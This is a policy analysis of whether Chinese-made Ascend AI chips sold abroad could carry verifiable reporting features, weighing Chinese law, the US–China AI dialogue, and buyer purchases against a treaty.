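Any Ascend chip that sends reports from abroad would need at least the Chinese government's tacit consent. China seems to have no rule specifically for governance features in exported AI chips, but it has general laws on data and cryptography that it could use to stop Huawei from offering them. Beijing has objected to such features in American chips sold to China, but it also wants Chinese technology to sell abroad.

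### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip and submit documents. According to CSIS, the claims that the chip could be tracked and shut down remotely had come from American experts, and Nvidia denied them. The summons cast doubt on a chip that Chinese companies had regained the chance to buy only weeks earlier, when the Trump administration lifted a restriction on its sale.

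Beijing may have feared that Washington could watch or disable computers inside China. It may also have wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives some support for the commercial motive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's more powerful H200s while it built up its own chip industry.

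Neither motive gives Beijing much reason to object to a verifiable Ascend chip in Malaysia. An Ascend chip in Johor could send information about a Malaysian site to a Malaysian ministry, whereas an H20 in Shanghai that reported to Nvidia would send information about a Chinese site to an American company. The Ascend sale would also help a Chinese company.

Chinese tenants would make this harder. A Chinese company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Johor might rent Ascend chips there instead. If the reports showed how much computing each account used, and the ministry passed them to Washington, American officials could use Huawei's hardware to monitor Chinese companies. A monthly count of the chips and their firmware would avoid this problem but leave out each account's usage, which is what BIS most wants to know.

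Exports of verifiable Chinese chips could also weaken Beijing's case against American ones. CSIS expects Beijing to present even limited tracking as American overreach and so encourage nonaligned countries to doubt American suppliers. That argument would be harder to make if Huawei's own chips reported their location. Huawei could answer that its chips report only to their owner, but not if they also reported to a US partner.

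### Beijing's support for technology exports

Huawei, with Beijing's backing, leads a campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad that covers more than chips. The Straits Times reported that Guo Ping, the chairman of Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in September 2026 that Ascend should be able to run every AI model, in China and elsewhere. Foreign buyers of Ascend chips could then use them with Chinese software and open Chinese models.

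China is also building a diplomatic group around AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. China has presented the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

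Beijing is therefore offering these countries technology without American conditions. The same hardware feature fits that offer well if it helps buyers check their own machines, but badly if they must turn it on to satisfy Washington.

### Chinese laws on data, keys and designs

Several Chinese laws could stop Huawei from giving foreign authorities what they would need to check an Ascend chip thoroughly:

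| Law or rule | What it restricts | Possible effect on verifiable Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021) | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without Beijing's approval | Huawei might be unable to show BIS its factory records of keys |
| Cryptography Law (2020) and its export list | Exporting some security chips and key-management products without a licence | Beijing could hold up the parts that store or manage keys |
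| Catalogue of restricted technology exports, as revised in 2020 | Transferring the design of cryptographic chips abroad without permission | A foreign laboratory might not get the design files |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese people or companies | Huawei could face legal trouble for a feature built to meet US export rules |
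| Rules on security flaws (2021) | Sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker | Foreign verifiers might hear late about a flaw that lets someone forge reports |

China's rules on security flaws also require a manufacturer to tell the industry ministry within two days of learning about a flaw. If a Malaysian engineer found a way to fake a report from an Ascend chip and told Huawei, the Chinese government would probably know before Huawei had fixed the chips in Johor.

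A basic report would raise few of these problems. The ministry needs only a public key to check a signature, and the private key never leaves the chip. If a server in Malaysia produces the reports and they are stored there, they are not data stored in China, so the Data Security Law should not cover them.

The laws matter much more for the evidence that would let an outsider trust Huawei itself. Factory key records, firmware source code and chip designs are mostly in China, and Beijing could block access to any of them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a US partner would have to consider that Huawei might have received an order it could not disclose.

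Chinese officials would have a lot of discretion, because they decide whether to grant an export licence and whether a foreign measure counts as discriminatory. The commerce ministry invoked the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in May 2025, when it threatened those who helped implement the American guidance on Ascend. It could use the same law against a buyer's attestation requirement, or ignore the requirement.

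### Prohibition, tolerance or a Chinese standard

Beijing could forbid Huawei to sell the features without passing a new law, either by refusing a licence or by giving a private instruction. Huawei would lose few sales at present, but a ban would make it easier for American companies to win the projects in Malaysia and Egypt. A ban seems most likely if a buyer wanted design files from China or if the reports went straight to BIS.

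Tolerating verification would take Beijing even less effort. It let Huawei show source code to British inspectors, and it could quietly allow location reports on chips sold abroad. The drawback for buyers is that Beijing could also quietly change its mind. A ministry planning to run its chips for five years would want Huawei to deliver the certificates and checking software at the start, so that a later order from Beijing could not stop the reports.

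If foreign sales grew, Beijing might prefer a standard of its own. A Chinese body would define the reports and sign the certificates, and the new cooperation organization could recommend the standard to its members. Control of the top certificate would be an obstacle, because a US partner that distrusts Huawei's signature is unlikely to accept a Chinese government agency's signature instead. Chinese encryption methods would be a minor obstacle, since international standards already include several of them.

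China tried something similar in 2003, when it announced that wireless equipment sold in the country would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard. Foreign companies could get the encryption method only by working with selected Chinese companies. The US government objected, and China postponed the requirement indefinitely in 2004. An Ascend standard could avoid much of that dispute if it let buyers add certificates from authorities they trust.

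China and the United States could also, in principle, write a standard together. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said in October 2026 that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, but he did not mention chips (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

The best guess is that the Chinese government would tolerate verifiable chips while foreign sales are small and the reports go to the chips' owners. The fifth premise is therefore more plausible than the H20 summons suggests, but only for a fairly weak form of verification.

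### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, met in New York on 20 September 2026 for trade talks that included the two countries' first dialogue on AI. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the dialogue took place under their existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations. Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November.

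On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover the evaluation of advanced models before release, human control, and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The channel was not yet working a week later, according to several people familiar with the discussions cited in Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*. They did not explain the delay. The two governments were still relying on direct contact between senior officials.

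Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military commitment, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

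United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether it did.

Chips are not among the topics the two governments have publicly set for the dialogue, but they come up in the wider relationship as a trade dispute. Roytburg listed looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September, and an analyst told Daily Sabah he expected Xi to raise the controls again in Shenzhen. Washington tightened the controls that same week.

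Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China, and his department helped write the November rule on remote access. He would therefore be well placed to offer looser controls in return for verifiable chips. There is no public sign that he has done so, or that Beijing has asked.

Washington and Beijing do not appear to have tried to agree on verifiable chips, so it is premature to claim that buyers could succeed where governments have failed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the two governments' dialogue began in September and has had little time to produce one. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks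 on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed the INF Treaty, which banned them, in 1987.

### The two routes side by side

| | Purchases by foreign buyers | Agreement between Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Who must consent | The buyer and Huawei, with both governments at least not objecting | Both governments, openly, and perhaps two-thirds of the US Senate |
| Which chips it covers | Ascend chips in the buyers' own data centres | Potentially all large groups of AI chips in both countries |
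| Who verifies | The buyer, and a US partner that receives its reports | Inspectors from the other country or a neutral body |
| What happens after a breach | The buyer can withhold money from Huawei, and Washington can stop the buyer's American chips | The other government can retaliate or leave |
| How easily someone can withdraw | A buyer can stop sharing reports at once | A treaty usually requires notice, but either side can leave |

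The market route still involves both governments. Washington can punish a buyer for using Ascend chips, and Beijing can stop Huawei from exporting them. But each government only has to let a sale go ahead. Trump would not have to defend a deal with Huawei in the Senate, and Xi would not have to accept American inspectors in China. Officials can more easily ignore 3,000 chips in Malaysia than sign an agreement covering every data centre in their own country.

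A treaty could allow checks that no customer could demand. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. A similar treaty could let inspectors at the factories that package Ascend chips count every new chip before Huawei sells it. A Malaysian ministry that buys Ascend chips sees only the ones in its own order and can't tell how many others exist.

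The best remedy for a breach depends on who committed it. If Huawei supplied false certificates, the ministry could refuse to pay or cancel its next order. It could also hold back a tenth of the price, about $4.9 million for 3,000 chips, until a laboratory had tested the reports. These measures would not help if the ministry itself secretly rented the chips to a military company. Only its US partner would then have a reason to act, and it would first have to detect the rental.

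The US and Chinese governments already have much stronger penalties to use against each other. Washington can restrict chip exports, and Beijing can restrict exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Such penalties could support an agreement, but they are expensive for both sides and hard to scale down for a small breach, such as 100 missing chips.

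Neither market pressure nor an agreement between governments offers much permanence. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after six months' notice. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on AI infrastructure last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them, and calls recent American chip policy inconsistent. In a recent example, Malaysia and the United States said on 18 November that American technology companies might help to build Malaysia's sovereign cloud. Two days later, according to KJZZ, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

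A contract has one practical advantage here. If Malaysia's relations with Washington broke down and the ministry stopped passing on its reports, a later government could start sharing them again without buying new chips.

### How many chips each route could cover

The share of Ascend production that foreign purchases could make verifiable is:

coverage = verifiable chips exported ÷ all Ascend chips made

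There appears to be no published total for Ascend exports, and estimates of output are poor. The figures below therefore combine reported numbers with round assumptions:

| Verifiable exports | Chips made in a year | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000, as in the earlier Malaysian plan | 200,000, the American estimate for 2025 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 (assumed) | 1,000,000 (assumed) | 1% |
| 30,100, if Malaysia's whole cloud budget went on 910Cs | 1,000,000 (assumed) | 3% |

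All of these shares are too high, because they leave out the chips that Huawei made in earlier years. They also cover none of the chips used for training in China. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia alone would hold 16 times as many Ascend chips as the 10,000 exports in the middle row.

Extending verification to every Ascend chip in China would still miss much of the AI training there. The Straits Times reported in September that leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used Chinese chips mostly to run the finished models. An agreement meant to cover training would have to include the Nvidia chips already in China, some of which smugglers brought in.

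The usefulness of counting chips also depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Chatham House points out that developers such as DeepSeek keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. If a model that needs 10,000 chips today needs 1,000 in a few years, an agreement that covers only the largest sites will no longer cover it. This would matter less to a ministry that receives reports from every chip it owns, but those reports would cover only its own buildings.

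Coverage can also be weighed against probability. Suppose an agreement would cover 80% of China's AI chips. Raising the chance of that agreement by 1.25 percentage points would then add as much expected coverage as making 1% of the chips verifiable for certain:

80% × 1.25% = 1%

Foreign purchases could therefore matter more for their effect on a later agreement than for the chips they cover. But if the purchases made an agreement 1.25 percentage points less likely, that would cancel out their benefit.

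### How foreign sales could make an agreement cheaper

Negotiators would find it easier to require a feature that already worked. CSIS says that major changes to a chip's design and manufacture usually take two to three years from concept to validation. If Washington and Beijing signed an agreement in 2030 and Huawei started work only then, its first compliant chips might appear in 2032 or 2033. At a million chips a year, Huawei would make at least two million more unverifiable chips in the meantime. If export sales had already paid for a tested design, Huawei could put it into chips for the Chinese market much sooner.

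Sales could also produce a shared standard. Malaysia, Thailand and Egypt would save money by asking for the same report format, and Huawei would prefer to support only one. After a few years, engineers in several countries would know what a normal Ascend report looked like, how often reports failed for innocent reasons, and how people had tried to cheat. American and Chinese negotiators could then discuss limits and inspections without first having to design a report format.

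Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, suggested a compatible order of events to the UN Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, he wanted countries to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems for checking one another's commitments. The designers of those systems could practise on verifiable chips in third countries.

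Huawei might come to support an agreement. If some of its customers required attestation, an agreement that imposed the same requirement on every Chinese vendor would remove its rivals' cost advantage. But Huawei would need a much larger export business for this to matter. An order of 3,000 chips is worth about $49 million, which would hardly persuade it to press Beijing for inspections of Chinese data centres.

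Market pressure would save negotiators less time if buyers got only firmware features. Those features would test the report format and the location check, but not the harder-to-design tamper protection that an agreement between rivals would probably need.

### How American approval could harden Beijing against the features

The H20 summons came about two months after senators introduced the Chip Security Act, and Chinese officials have since had more reasons to connect chip security with American pressure. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule, and The Straits Times reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. If verifiable Ascend chips became known as the kind Washington permits, Beijing might treat the verification features as part of the controls and forbid them. A Chinese negotiator would then find it harder to accept the same features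 in a later agreement.

The second and fifth of the five premises conflict. A published BIS exception for Ascend chips that met an attestation standard would do the most to satisfy American partners, as the second premise requires. But it would also let an American agency decide which Huawei exports were acceptable. Beijing would be very unlikely to welcome that, so the exception would make the fifth premise less likely to hold.

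The objection is weaker than it may look, because Beijing sometimes accepts foreign conditions on Chinese products. DJI complied with the FAA's drone rule, which was also American, with no apparent protest from Beijing. But that rule applied to every manufacturer and concerned American airspace. A special exception for Huawei in a third country, during a dispute over chips, would be much more provocative.

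A buyer could reduce the risk by writing its own requirement. Malaysia could ask every supplier of AI accelerators, including Nvidia, for the same signed reports, citing the need to protect its data and prevent theft. Huawei would then be meeting a Malaysian procurement rule, which Beijing would have little reason to treat as a sanction. The ministry could later decide in private which reports to share with its US partner.

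Washington would have to cooperate by staying quiet, and its silence would reassure other buyers less than a published exception would. An ASEAN standard might give those buyers more confidence, because several governments would be asking for the same reports and Washington would find it harder to punish any one of them for buying chips that met the standard.
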